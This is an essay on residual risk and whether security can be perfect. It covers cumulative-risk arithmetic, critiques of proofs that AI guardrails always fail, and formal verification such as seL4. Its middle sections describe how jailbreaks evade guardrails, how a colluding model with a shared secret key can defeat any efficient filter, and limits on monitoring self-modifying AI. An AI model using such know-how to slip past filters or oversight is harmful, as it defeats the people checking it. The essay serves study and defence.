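# Residual risk and the limits of security for technologies that can cause catastrophe

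## What residual risk is and how small risks add up

Residual risk is the probability and severity of harm that remain after safeguards are in place. A driver can still die in a car with seat belts, airbags and good brakes, and no additional equipment can reduce that chance to zero. Engineers, insurers and security specialists mostly apply the idea to losses that a society can absorb and learn from. It is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, laboratory pathogens or very capable AI systems, where one failure could kill millions of people. For these technologies, it matters a great deal whether any safeguard can be guaranteed never to fail and, if none can, how much money and effort to spend on the remaining risk.

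### The basic terms

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who write technical standards, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It defines residual risk as the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. NIST's *residual risk*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives nearly the same definition for computer security. Both definitions imply that a product is rarely, if ever, free of risk. The ISO/IEC guide advises writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because readers take it as a promise, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

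Safety is protection against accidents, such as a chlorine leak from a corroded valve at a chemical plant. Security is protection against people or systems that try to cause harm, such as a saboteur who opens the valve. Security failures are harder to predict from past rates because a saboteur, unlike corrosion, looks for the weakest valve. A guarantee is a claim that failure is impossible, not just improbable, under stated assumptions. For example, a plant that keeps no chlorine on site cannot leak chlorine, but this guarantee can be relied on only as far as the inventory can be trusted.

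Defence in depth means using several safeguards in series, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. If the plant has three barriers against a leak, each barrier fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, then all three fail together one time in a thousand. The risk can be much higher if the failures are not independent. If one time in a hundred a flood cuts the power to every barrier and they all fail, the chance of a leak is about 1.1%, eleven times the first figure. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw defeats several safeguards together.

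The hazard rate is the probability of failure per unit of time, given that no failure has yet occurred. If a plant has a constant hazard rate of 1% a year and has never had a major leak, its chance of having one in the coming year is 1%, whether it opened last spring or forty years ago. Expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 1% yearly chance of a leak that costs 200 million dollars is an expected loss of 2 million dollars a year. Expected loss doesn't account for whether people can recover from an accident, which matters for catastrophes. A one-in-a-hundred chance of ten deaths and a one-in-ten-million chance of a million deaths both have an expected loss of a tenth of a death, but the survivors of the smaller accident can recover and rebuild the plant with better valves.

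### Three meanings of "perfectly secure"

People who call a system perfectly secure may mean that failure is impossible, that nobody knows of a flaw, or that failure is unlikely enough to accept.

Only a proof can support a claim that something is impossible, but according to Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Security*, a formal proof shows only that particular properties hold within a particular model of the software, under particular assumptions. One of his examples is the consensus protocol that Bitcoin uses to agree on its record of payments. Researchers proved that the protocol has two properties, safety and liveness (roughly, that honest participants do not end up with conflicting records, and that the record keeps growing). The proof did not rule out malicious participants voting more than once, or an attacker splitting the network in two. Ruling those out requires proving further properties.

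Not knowing of any flaw in a system gives much weaker assurance than knowing that it has none. In 2018 Google added an image-cropping tool called Markup to its Android phones. Security researchers discovered in 2023 that the tool marked the unwanted part of a picture as cropped but left the data in the file, so users who cropped the number out of a photograph of a credit card may have sent the number anyway. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure.

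Deciding whether a system is safe enough requires estimating how likely it is to fail and judging whether that risk is acceptable. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide to analysing catastrophic risks from AI, expresses the estimate in "nines of reliability". A system that succeeds with probability p has k nines, where k = −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. How many nines are enough depends on what is at stake and who bears the risk. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Showing that a system can fail therefore refutes a claim that failure is impossible, but does not establish whether the risk is tolerable.

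### The claim that every security system eventually fails

The idea that nothing is perfectly safe is old. The first edition of the standards guide, ISO/IEC's *Guide 51* (1990), already includes the sentence "There can be no absolute safety." *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) turned this idea into a prediction. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. His co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is apparently a joke. The journal version, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), makes the same claim and lists him as the only author.

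Yampolskiy and Spellchecker call this prediction the Fundamental Theorem of Security: "Every security system will eventually fail". They advise anyone whose system hasn't failed yet to "just wait longer". They find this alarming because AI safety has a stricter goal than cybersecurity. Cybersecurity aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, since a victim usually loses money or privacy and the defenders get another try. Safety for a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, has to aim for no successful attacks at all, because a single failure might leave nobody to learn from it. They think this standard is unreachable because human values are inconsistent and change over time, nobody could verify that a machine that rewrites itself will keep the values its makers gave it, and all programs have bugs. They conclude that the best available outcome is a "probabilistically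 safe" system.

The name "theorem" is misleading. A theorem follows from definitions and axioms, and this one rests on a list. Forgers have faked signatures, thieves have picked locks, prisoners have escaped from the most secure prisons, hackers have broken cryptographic protocols, and so on through some twenty cases, followed by a timeline of AI failures from 1959 to 2016. From the timeline the paper generalises that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. (Mathematical proofs that certain safeguards cannot be complete do exist, but they are arguments of another kind.)

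The list is weak inductive evidence because it includes only failures. Burglars have picked some locks, but most locks are probably never picked. The paper's own introduction also mentions a difficult case for its prediction, which is that computers learned to play a perfect game of checkers in 2007. A program that follows a perfect strategy will never lose through a bad move, however long it plays. The hardware may break, but that would be a failure of an assumption behind the guarantee. The prediction also can't be tested, because the reply to any finite run of success is to wait longer. This asymmetry is a reason to distrust the claim of inevitable failure, much as Herley's is a reason to distrust claims of security.

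### The arithmetic of repeated exposure

If a system fails with probability p in each period, it survives n periods with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% a year, that chance is 9.6% over a decade and 63% over a century, and it approaches 100% as n grows.

Opponents of nuclear weapons used this reasoning long before anyone applied it to AI. In the Cold War essay *Nuclear War*, Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, compares deterrence to Russian roulette. Someone who fires a six-chambered revolver at his own head once a day will soon be dead. With 600 chambers, he would survive a hundred times as long on average and have about a 5% chance of dying in the first month, but he would still eventually die. Hellman counts small wars, false alarms and stray missiles as pulls of the trigger, and concludes that over a century they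 make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

The formula assumes that p stays the same. In The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye objects that in human affairs one event can change the odds of the next. He argues that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. He also recalls that in 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow called nuclear war within ten years "a mathematical certainty". Even a 99% chance over ten years would have required a risk of about 37% every year.

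Nye also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, the designer of the first hydrogen bomb. If the probability of nuclear war is 1% this year and people cut it by a fifth each year, the chance that nuclear war ever happens is only 5%. A slower decline also limits the total risk. If the risk is 1% a year for ten years, 0.5% a year for the next ten, and keeps halving every decade, the chance of ever failing is about 18%, or about 14% if the risk falls smoothly instead of in steps.

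| Yearly risk | Failure within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.5%, constant | 4.9% | 39% | 99% | 100% |
| 1%, halving every decade | 9.6% | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| 1%, falling each year to 80% of its last value | 4.4% | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 2.9% | 5.1% | 7.2% | 100% |

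If p₁, p₂, p₃, … are the risks in each period, given survival until then, the probability of surviving every period is the product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. When each risk is below one, this product is greater than zero if and only if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

The proof uses logarithms. Since ln(1 − p) is never greater than −p, the chance of surviving n periods is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + … + pₙ), which goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks eventually fall below one half, and from then on ln(1 − p) is never less than −2p. The logarithm of the survival probability therefore stays finite, and the probability itself stays above zero. Because each p is already conditional on survival, the periods need not be independent, which answers Nye's objection to the coin-toss model. Statisticians use the same result when they study lifespans.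 *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) explains that if the cumulative hazard stays finite over unlimited time, the probability of survival does not fall to zero. The remaining probability is sometimes called the "cure fraction".

Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applies the idea to anything that can last or perish, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation, and measures the total danger in "years at risk". This is the number of years at the starting level of risk that would be as dangerous as the whole infinite future. Garwin's sequence amounts to five years at risk, and halving the risk every decade amounts to about twenty.

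Halving the risk of war every year never brings it to zero, as some campaigners point out in Nye's account. But if the risk starts at 1%, the risks for all future years add up to only 2%. A single improvement only buys time, so the second row of the table ends at 100% just as the first does. Hellman was right that cutting the arsenals in half once would not change the long-run result if the risk then stayed constant. Failure is also certain eventually if the risk keeps falling towards zero but too slowly for the sum to be finite, as in the last row. Even so, it can be too remote to matter to anyone. In that row, the chance of a failure is still only about 13% after a million years, and it reaches one half after something like 10³⁰ years.

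Redundancy can satisfy the condition if the copies fail independently. Eubanks imagines someone who keeps data on one hard drive in the first year, two in the second, three in the third, and so on, replacing any that break. Even if each drive has a 50% chance of failing each year, the data have about a 29% chance of lasting forever. But if there is also a constant yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the drives at once, the probability of the data lasting forever drops to zero.

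The Fundamental Theorem therefore depends on the unstated premise that risk does not fall fast enough to meet the finite-sum condition. This may well be correct for AI, because the condition requires endless improvement, and the hazard rate may rise if the defender's opponents also improve. Yampolskiy made roughly this argument on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), where he said that control of superintelligence would need a "perpetual safety machine" that never slips, no matter how advanced AI becomes or who attacks it. But this is a forecast of how the hazard rate will change, and a list of broken locks provides very little evidence for it.

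### Whether zero is the right target

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that zero risk is impossible for real systems, because of adversaries, rare events and dangers nobody has thought of. But they criticize researchers who try to design an ideal AI that would be completely safe in theory. "Requiring perfection often makes the perfect become an enemy of the good", they write, and this criticism also applies to anyone who treats a probabilistically safe system as a defeat. They argue that experiments on existing systems weed out bad ideas faster than work at a whiteboard, and that people tend to discover the important variables in a complex system by accident, while testing it. They add that safety features cost more when engineers have to add them late, and that a government facing a crisis will want tools that have already worked somewhere.

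Reducing a risk is worthwhile even if it only delays a catastrophe, although philosophers and economists dispute how much such a delay is worth when later risk persists. With a constant hazard rate, each added nine of reliability cuts the risk tenfold and makes the average wait for a catastrophe ten times as long. Going from 1% a year to 0.1%, for example, lowers the chance of failure within a century from 63% to under 10%. Böhme makes a similar argument about software security. He thinks we must assume that any sufficiently large program contains exploitable flaws, but he writes that fishermen have good reason to use nets even though some fish will slip through every one. He recommends looking for a flaw that got through, repairing both the program and the method that missed it, and starting again.

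Repair of this kind requires that somebody is still there to do it, and here the reply is weaker. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that existential risks, those that could permanently curtail humanity's potential, "cannot be tolerated even once". They infer that work on reliability should never stop. One could equally infer that nobody should build a system whose residual risk includes such an outcome until that risk is far lower, and the case for steady improvement does not settle which inference is right. In 2016 Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw no conceivable way to enforce a rule against building general AI, since falling hardware costs would let small teams build it. Ten years later, on The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence. Like the plant with no chlorine, a ban offers a guarantee because a system that is never built cannot fail. But a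 ban is also a security system, with some chance each year that somebody breaks it, and it would hold forever only if those chances, too, had a finite sum.

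## A 2026 proof that AI guardrails cannot be complete

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had only a list of past failures to support their claim that every security system eventually fails. In 2026 a government scientist published what looked like a proof for one kind of security system, the guardrails around AI models. A guardrail is a rule, filter or classifier meant to stop an AI system from giving prohibited help, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the guardrails.

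On 9 June 2026 NIST announced that Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists, had extended the work of the logician Kurt Gödel to AI. According to the announcement, some prompt can always get an AI system to ignore its guardrails, and "it's just a matter of finding it". The trade press repeated this claim without questioning it, for example in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026).

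Vassilev's main theorem is true, but it is about the lengths of computer programs and does not imply that a jailbreak exists. Other theorems do limit what guardrails can do, under conditions that also show what defenders can still achieve.

### The checker, the policy and the prohibited prompts

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers an organisation that runs a chatbot and wants to block some prompts. He released the paper in December 2025, and the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026. The argument uses three objects:

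- The policy, Π, is the organisation's standard for which prompts are unacceptable.
- The prohibited set, Γ, contains every prompt that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".
- The checker, C(T, p), is a program that takes a statement T and a proposed proof p. It returns 1 if and only if T is true and p is a proof of T that it can verify.

Vassilev uses "checker" as a general name for guardrails, from cleaning training data to filtering a model's output. But most real guardrails do a different job. For example, a filter decides whether to block a prompt without needing a proof.

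He first shows that the prohibited set is infinite if prompts can have any length. Adding harmless words to a prohibited prompt produces a longer one that is still prohibited, so there is no longest prohibited prompt.

### The proof of Theorem 2

Under Theorem 2, for every checker there is some truth about the prohibited prompts that it cannot verify, whatever proof it receives. The idea goes back to Gödel, who proved in 1931 that if a consistent system of axioms is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and a computer can list the axioms, the system can neither prove nor refute some statements. In 1974 the mathematician Gregory Chaitin reached a similar result using program lengths. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A very short program can print a million zeros, but a typical string of a million random bits has no program much shorter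 than itself.

Vassilev follows Chaitin's route:

1. Choose a whole number n. For a prohibited prompt x, let T be the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is longer than n bits".
2. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of n bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since there are infinitely many prohibited prompts, T is true of infinitely many of them.
3. Write a program that goes through the prohibited prompts and all possible proofs in order of length. It stops as soon as the checker accepts a proof of T for some x, and outputs that x.
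4. This program consists of the checker, a fixed search procedure and the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n, the whole program is therefore shorter than n bits.
5. Suppose that it stops and outputs x. Then a program shorter than n bits outputs x, so T is false of x. But the checker accepts only proofs of true statements. The program therefore never stops, and the checker never verifies T for any prohibited prompt.

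For example, suppose the checker and the search procedure together take up a million bits and n is two million. Writing n takes 21 bits, so the search program is 1,000,021 bits long. If it ever output a prompt, it would have produced something that the checker had certified as needing a program of more than two million bits.

The argument works, but it is nearly the same as Chaitin's theorem. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of such theorems, describes Chaitin's theorem as a limit on any formal system's ability to prove the Kolmogorov complexity of strings beyond some length. Vassilev's main change is to restrict the search to prohibited prompts. This causes a problem because step 3, as he writes it, needs a procedure that picks out every prohibited prompt up to a given length, and such a procedure could be used as a perfect filter. Searching through all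 strings avoids this assumption, but then the proof doesn't use the fact that the prompts are prohibited, so the theorem applies equally to harmless prompts, such as those about the weather.

### Whether a jailbreak follows

Vassilev concludes directly from Theorem 2 that there are adversarial prompts "that will evade any policy". This doesn't follow, because the truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of the shortest program that outputs a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without that information. When Vassilev introduces T, he gives a more relevant example, the statement that x is a prompt that is unacceptable under the policy, but the proof uses the statement about program length instead. Every prompt in the proof also comes from Γ, which by his definition contains only prompts that the policy blocks.

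The gap is easiest to see with a filter that blocks every prompt. Theorem 2 still holds, yet no harmful prompt gets through. This filter does not meet Vassilev's definition of an aligned system, which blocks undesirable prompts and processes acceptable ones, but other counterexamples do. Suppose a policy prohibits exactly the prompts that contain the word "chlorine". The prohibited set is infinite and Theorem 2 applies to it, but a filter that searches for the word blocks every prohibited prompt and lets all the others through.

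The word "chlorine" is a poor guide to whether a request is dangerous. Organisations want to block harmful requests, but nobody has an exact rule for recognising them, which is probably a large part of why guardrails fail. Vassilev told NIST that the trouble with AI systems is that their input is human language, which is too rich and ambiguous for a finite set of rules to control. That is a good reason to expect jailbreaks, but the evidence for it is the record of successful attacks, and Gödel's theorem does not strengthen that evidence.

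Having finitely many rules is not enough to make a system incomplete, though NIST's announcement also relies on the idea that Gödel found limits in every such system and that guardrails are one. Gumbau Mezquita points out in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) that the theory of real closed fields, which covers the algebra of the real numbers, is complete and decidable. A computer can determine whether any statement in it is true, because the theory is too weak to define the whole numbers.

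### The version for prompts of limited length

Real chatbots limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. Vassilev's Theorem 3 extends the claim to finite sets of prompts, and its proof has two cases.

Programs of at most n bits may be able to output every prohibited prompt. In that case T is false for all those prompts, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never verifies T. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker cannot verify, and here the proof gives only a false one, which the checker is right to reject.

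For the case where short programs cannot output every prohibited prompt, Vassilev repeats the earlier argument, in which n grows until the search program is shorter than n bits. But n cannot grow freely here, because a program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it. Once n is slightly greater than the length of the longest prompt in bits, T is false of every prompt. By Vassilev's estimate of four characters per token (the unit in which models read text), a limit of a million tokens allows about four million characters. At eight bits per character, that is 32 million bits, or four megabytes. The argument does not cover checkers larger than this. A large enough checker could contain a table of all the true statements of this kind, since there are finitely many, so Theorem 3 does not hold for every checker.

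Nobody could build that table. Vassilev similarly points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt that fits within the limit. This is a serious practical obstacle, but being unable to test every prompt doesn't prove that a harmful one gets through. He also observes that there are far fewer rules than possible prompts. But one rule can cover a huge number of prompts, as the chlorine rule does.

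As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a criticism of the proof. In the preprint's abstract, Vassilev attributes the results to an extension of Gödel's theorem, but his abstract in the journal doesn't mention Gödel. A month after the journal published the paper, NIST made Gödel central to its announcement.

### Filters that cannot tell harmful prompts from harmless ones

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a theorem that really is about filters. They require a filter to accept, with high probability, the prompts from an "innocent prompt generator", a simple program that produces many different harmless prompts. This rules out a filter that blocks everything. They also assume that the filter is much faster than the model it protects. They argue that if the filter were as powerful as the model, people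 could use the filter instead, and somebody would still have to make sure that it was aligned.

Under these conditions, for any generator of innocent prompts, there exist an adversarial generator of about the same speed and a language model that produces harmful outputs from the adversarial prompts. No filter much faster than the model can tell the adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that can be locked quickly but take a long, predictable amount of computing to open. In a version from 1996, opening the puzzle means repeatedly squaring a number and keeping only the remainder after division by the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help much. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can take a shortcut. Cryptographers believe that nobody else can, but they have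 not proved it. In the construction, the model has enough time to open a puzzle containing a harmful request, but the filter does not.

Ball and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a model that shares a secret key with the attacker. In that case, no filter that runs in polynomial time (roughly, any amount of time that computer scientists count as feasible) can recognise the adversarial prompts. This result needs only the weaker assumption that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Filtering the model's answers doesn't avoid the problem either. They show that for every model there is a second model whose answers are harmful by some standard, but which no efficient filter can tell from the first model's answers, even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

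Ball and colleagues prove their theorem by designing a language model for the purpose, so it establishes only that such a model exists. They concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. In 2016 an attacker stole over 60 million dollars through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case in smart contracts, which are programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. This is a reason to take the construction seriously, but it does not show that any commercial model behaves this way.

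The paper concludes that filters with no access to a model's internals cannot make the model safe. This is fair as a worst-case claim about models that nobody trusts. Developers can still train the model to refuse, inspect its internals, or pay for a filter as powerful as the model. They can also restrict which prompts a service accepts. The proof depends on harmless prompts being varied enough to disguise harmful ones, and they aren't if the service answers only a short list of questions. But such a service also turns away every harmless question that isn't on the list.

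### Rice's theorem and AI systems that write programs

AI systems also write and run programs, and Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits what algorithms can determine about programs. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program does, such as whether it ever deletes a file. If some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether the program has it. The theorem does not cover properties of how the code is written, such as whether it is under a hundred lines long, which a computer can check by counting.

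The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a particular input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, someone could write a program that reads another program's code, uses the algorithm to predict whether that program stops when it runs on its own code, and then does the opposite. If this new program ran on its own code, it would stop exactly when the algorithm predicted that it would not.

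Now suppose that someone has a perfect safety checker, and that a program counts as safe if it never deletes a company's records. To find out whether program M stops on input w, write a new program with two steps:

1. Simulate M on w without touching anything else.
2. If the simulation stops, delete the records.

The new program is safe if and only if M never stops on w. The perfect checker would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist. The same construction works for other semantic properties. If a program that does nothing has the property, step 2 copies the behaviour of some program that lacks it, and vice versa.

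Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, published in November, examines which half of the checker's job is impossible. He imagines a gatekeeper that reads the programs an AI assistant submits and must back each verdict with evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The answer depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
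|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes, but some programs take about as long to check as to run |

An observer who sees a program delete the records knows it has committed a violation, but can't conclude from a thousand harmless steps that the next one will be harmless too. One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true.

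He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook cannot certify, provided the rulebook never certifies an unsafe one. The program searches for a proof of its own safety that the rulebook would accept, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. Certifying the program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook never certifies it, and the program never performs the action. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's proofs. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar program to show that people who trust a checker never to make a false claim can prove that the program behaves well, even though the checker cannot certify it.

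In these constructions, a cautious gatekeeper rejects a safe program, which is the opposite of a jailbreak. They do not imply that an unsafe program gets in.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper needs a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and no forbidden program. The list can leave out other safe programs, so the gatekeeper doesn't have to judge every program correctly. Several systems already work like this. The eBPF verifier, which screens small programs that run inside an operating system's core, admits only those it can prove safe. Proof-carrying code requires each program to come with its own proof. Ethereum limits the computation in every transaction. A sandbox lets a program start and blocks the forbidden action if the program attempts it.

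Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still prove things about a particular program, even one as large as an operating-system kernel.

Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that hard cases are rare unless someone deliberately creates them. He generated 2.2 million random short programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for only eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs in the longest group, but running them for 128 steps missed none. He then wrote programs designed to defeat particular gatekeepers. Every gatekeeper that took less time than a full run misjudged the program written to defeat it, at all eight time limits he tried. The two experiments illustrate the difference between safety, which deals with accidents, and security, which deals with attackers, although random instructions are a crude model of accidents. Pérez-Acle also cautions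 that other kinds of programs would give other error rates.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker worried that nobody could verify an AI that rewrites its own code. Gumbau Mezquita formalises this worry by proving that no algorithm can determine, for every system certified as safe, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Having another AI supervise the changes doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI that needed auditing. He concludes that a safety certificate can last only if the system has stopped changing its behaviour, in which case he no longer considers it general.

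The theorem rules out a method that works for all self-modifying systems, so that conclusion is too strong if it means that no particular system could ever have a lasting guarantee. Someone could still build a system with a fixed outer program that accepts only changes that come with a proof that the new version keeps a stated safety property. The property would then survive any number of changes, as long as the outer program and the hardware worked correctly. The system would have to reject safe changes that nobody could prove safe, and the guarantee would cover only the stated property.

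Gumbau Mezquita argues that no verification method can always be right, always reach a verdict and always finish in a reasonable time, so every practical method, including proof requirements of this kind, sacrifices at least one of these. He accepts that a single fixed, finite system can be verified in principle, though in the worst case this would take far too long.

### Making attacks too expensive

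Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on his theorem. He recommends that organisations employ red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do, and keep updating the guardrails to block whatever the red teams find. He also recommends preparing to limit the damage from successful attacks and to recover quickly. He notes that the proof doesn't show how to find a jailbreak, and that a prompt that worked against the old guardrails may fail against the new ones.

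The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak cost more than attackers can pay. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $1 and has a one-in-10,000 chance of working. A jailbreak then costs $10,000 on average, and an update that cuts the chance of success by a factor of ten raises this to $100,000. That would deter a fraudster who hopes to make $20,000, but not a government that wants a weapon. Vassilev says finding unknown flaws in conventional software has often taken the resources of a state, and he wants jailbreaks to become similarly hard to find.

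One difficulty is that attackers can share what they find. Vassilev himself warns that when hackers discover a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it soon afterwards in other systems that share it. The first attacker may pay 100,000 dollars, but those who copy the method pay almost nothing until the defenders repair the flaw, so the speed of repair matters as much as the cost of discovery. Quick recovery works well when a company can undo the damage, for example by cancelling stolen passwords, but it helps much less when the harm is permanent, as when someone has read instructions for a biological weapon.

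## A verified operating-system kernel and a browser searched by AI

Vassilev wants jailbreaks to become as expensive to find as flaws in ordinary software. Browser makers long aimed for no more than that. According to *The zero-days are numbered*, an April 2026 post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the industry had quietly accepted that it would never remove every exploitable flaw, so it tried to make each one too expensive for most attackers. Mozilla now believes it can find them all by searching its code with AI. In 2009, researchers in Australia had taken another approach, proving that a program has no flaws of a given kind. Rice's theorem does not rule out such a proof for a single program.

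### What the seL4 proof establishes

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a flaw in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe a small kernel of that name and its formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. A computer checked every step of the proof, which links three descriptions of the kernel:

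- The abstract specification states what each request to the kernel should do.
- The executable specification adds the data structures and algorithms.
- The third description is the program itself, 8,700 lines in the programming language C.

In a method called refinement, the researchers define when a state of the C program corresponds to a state of the executable specification. They then prove that for every step the program takes from a corresponding state, the specification allows a step that leads to another corresponding state. So if the two start in corresponding states, they stay in corresponding states however long the kernel runs. The same argument links the executable specification to the abstract one, so the C code can do only what the abstract specification allows.

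It follows that the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, and that no program can take it over by sending it a malformed request. The proof holds whatever other programs try to do with the memory they can reach, so it covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones. It therefore guarantees security as well as safety, and it doesn't depend on an estimate of how clever attackers are.

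Building the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, including nine spent on tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The proof is 200,000 lines long. Much of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are facts that remain true after every operation. One example is that a reference to an object leads to an object of the right type.

The work also exposed mistakes. Students using the kernel in several projects and colleagues starting to adapt it to another type of processor had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. Relating the two specifications had already led to about 500 changes in them, about half of them involving bugs in the design.

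Klein and colleagues expected the proof for a second, similar kernel to take six person-years. The finished proof covers about 7,500 lines of C. Even if effort grew only in proportion to the amount of code, a proof for a million lines would take around 800 person-years. Firefox has millions of lines, many of them decades old, and its developers did not write them to be formally verified.

### Failures outside a valid proof

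Klein and colleagues write that verification "can never be absolute" because a proof has to start from assumptions. They assumed that the hardware, the compiler (which translates C into processor instructions), 600 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel all worked correctly. They also concede that the proof cannot show that the specification describes what users want. But they argue that the specification is easier for people to check than the C code, because it uses simpler concepts and is about a third as long when both are in the same notation.

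Researchers can later prove some of the assumptions that a proof relies on. The blog microkerneldude, by the seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser, reports a later proof that covers the compiled program, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted. The guarantee still depends on the processor working correctly.

In January 2018 researchers disclosed two processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre, that show how much can go wrong at that level. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions it will need next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces in the cache, a small store of recently used data. Meltdown exploited these traces to read the kernel's memory:

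1. The attacker's program tries to read a forbidden byte, which has one of 256 possible values.
2. Before the processor has finished checking permissions, it uses the byte's value to choose one of 256 places in the attacker's own memory and loads the data there into the cache.
3. The processor notices the violation and cancels both steps.
4. The attacker's program times how long it takes to read each of the 256 places. The fast one reveals the byte.

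Spectre instead induces another program to leak its own secrets through the cache, and it affected a wider range of processors.

Neither attack makes an instruction return a wrong result, so a theorem about results remains true. One of the seL4 invariants is that the kernel's memory appears in the address space of every program. This design is efficient, but it relies on the processor to stop ordinary programs from reading that memory. Meltdown broke this protection on most Intel processors of the time, though not on the older ARM chip for which Klein and colleagues wrote their proof. If they had proved the same design correct for a vulnerable Intel chip, the proof would have been valid and the kernel would still have leaked data. The flaws were also a common-cause failure on a huge scale, because most of the world's computers use one of a few processor designs.

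Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for more ordinary gaps. They examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep data consistent across several servers even when some crash. They read the code and ran tests for more than eight months, sometimes disrupting the network and the file system, and found 16 bugs.

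| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unproved code connecting the verified program to the network and operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could approve an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | A specification did not require a server to carry out a duplicated request only once |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol errors in the verified systems, which is impressive because they searched specifically for them and found that mature systems without proofs have many. Verification worked where the developers had applied it. The bugs were concentrated in a few hundred lines at the edges of the verified code, where the developers had made assumptions about the outside world. In Verdi, for example, a client could hide extra commands inside a piece of text, and the server would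 carry them out.

The study covered only three prototypes and left out bugs in the operating systems and hardware, but it suggests that testing should focus on the unproved parts. The researchers built a toolkit that tests only those parts, and it detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Searching Firefox with AI

Mozilla began its search in February 2026 with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 and fixed 22 security bugs as a result. It then used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview.

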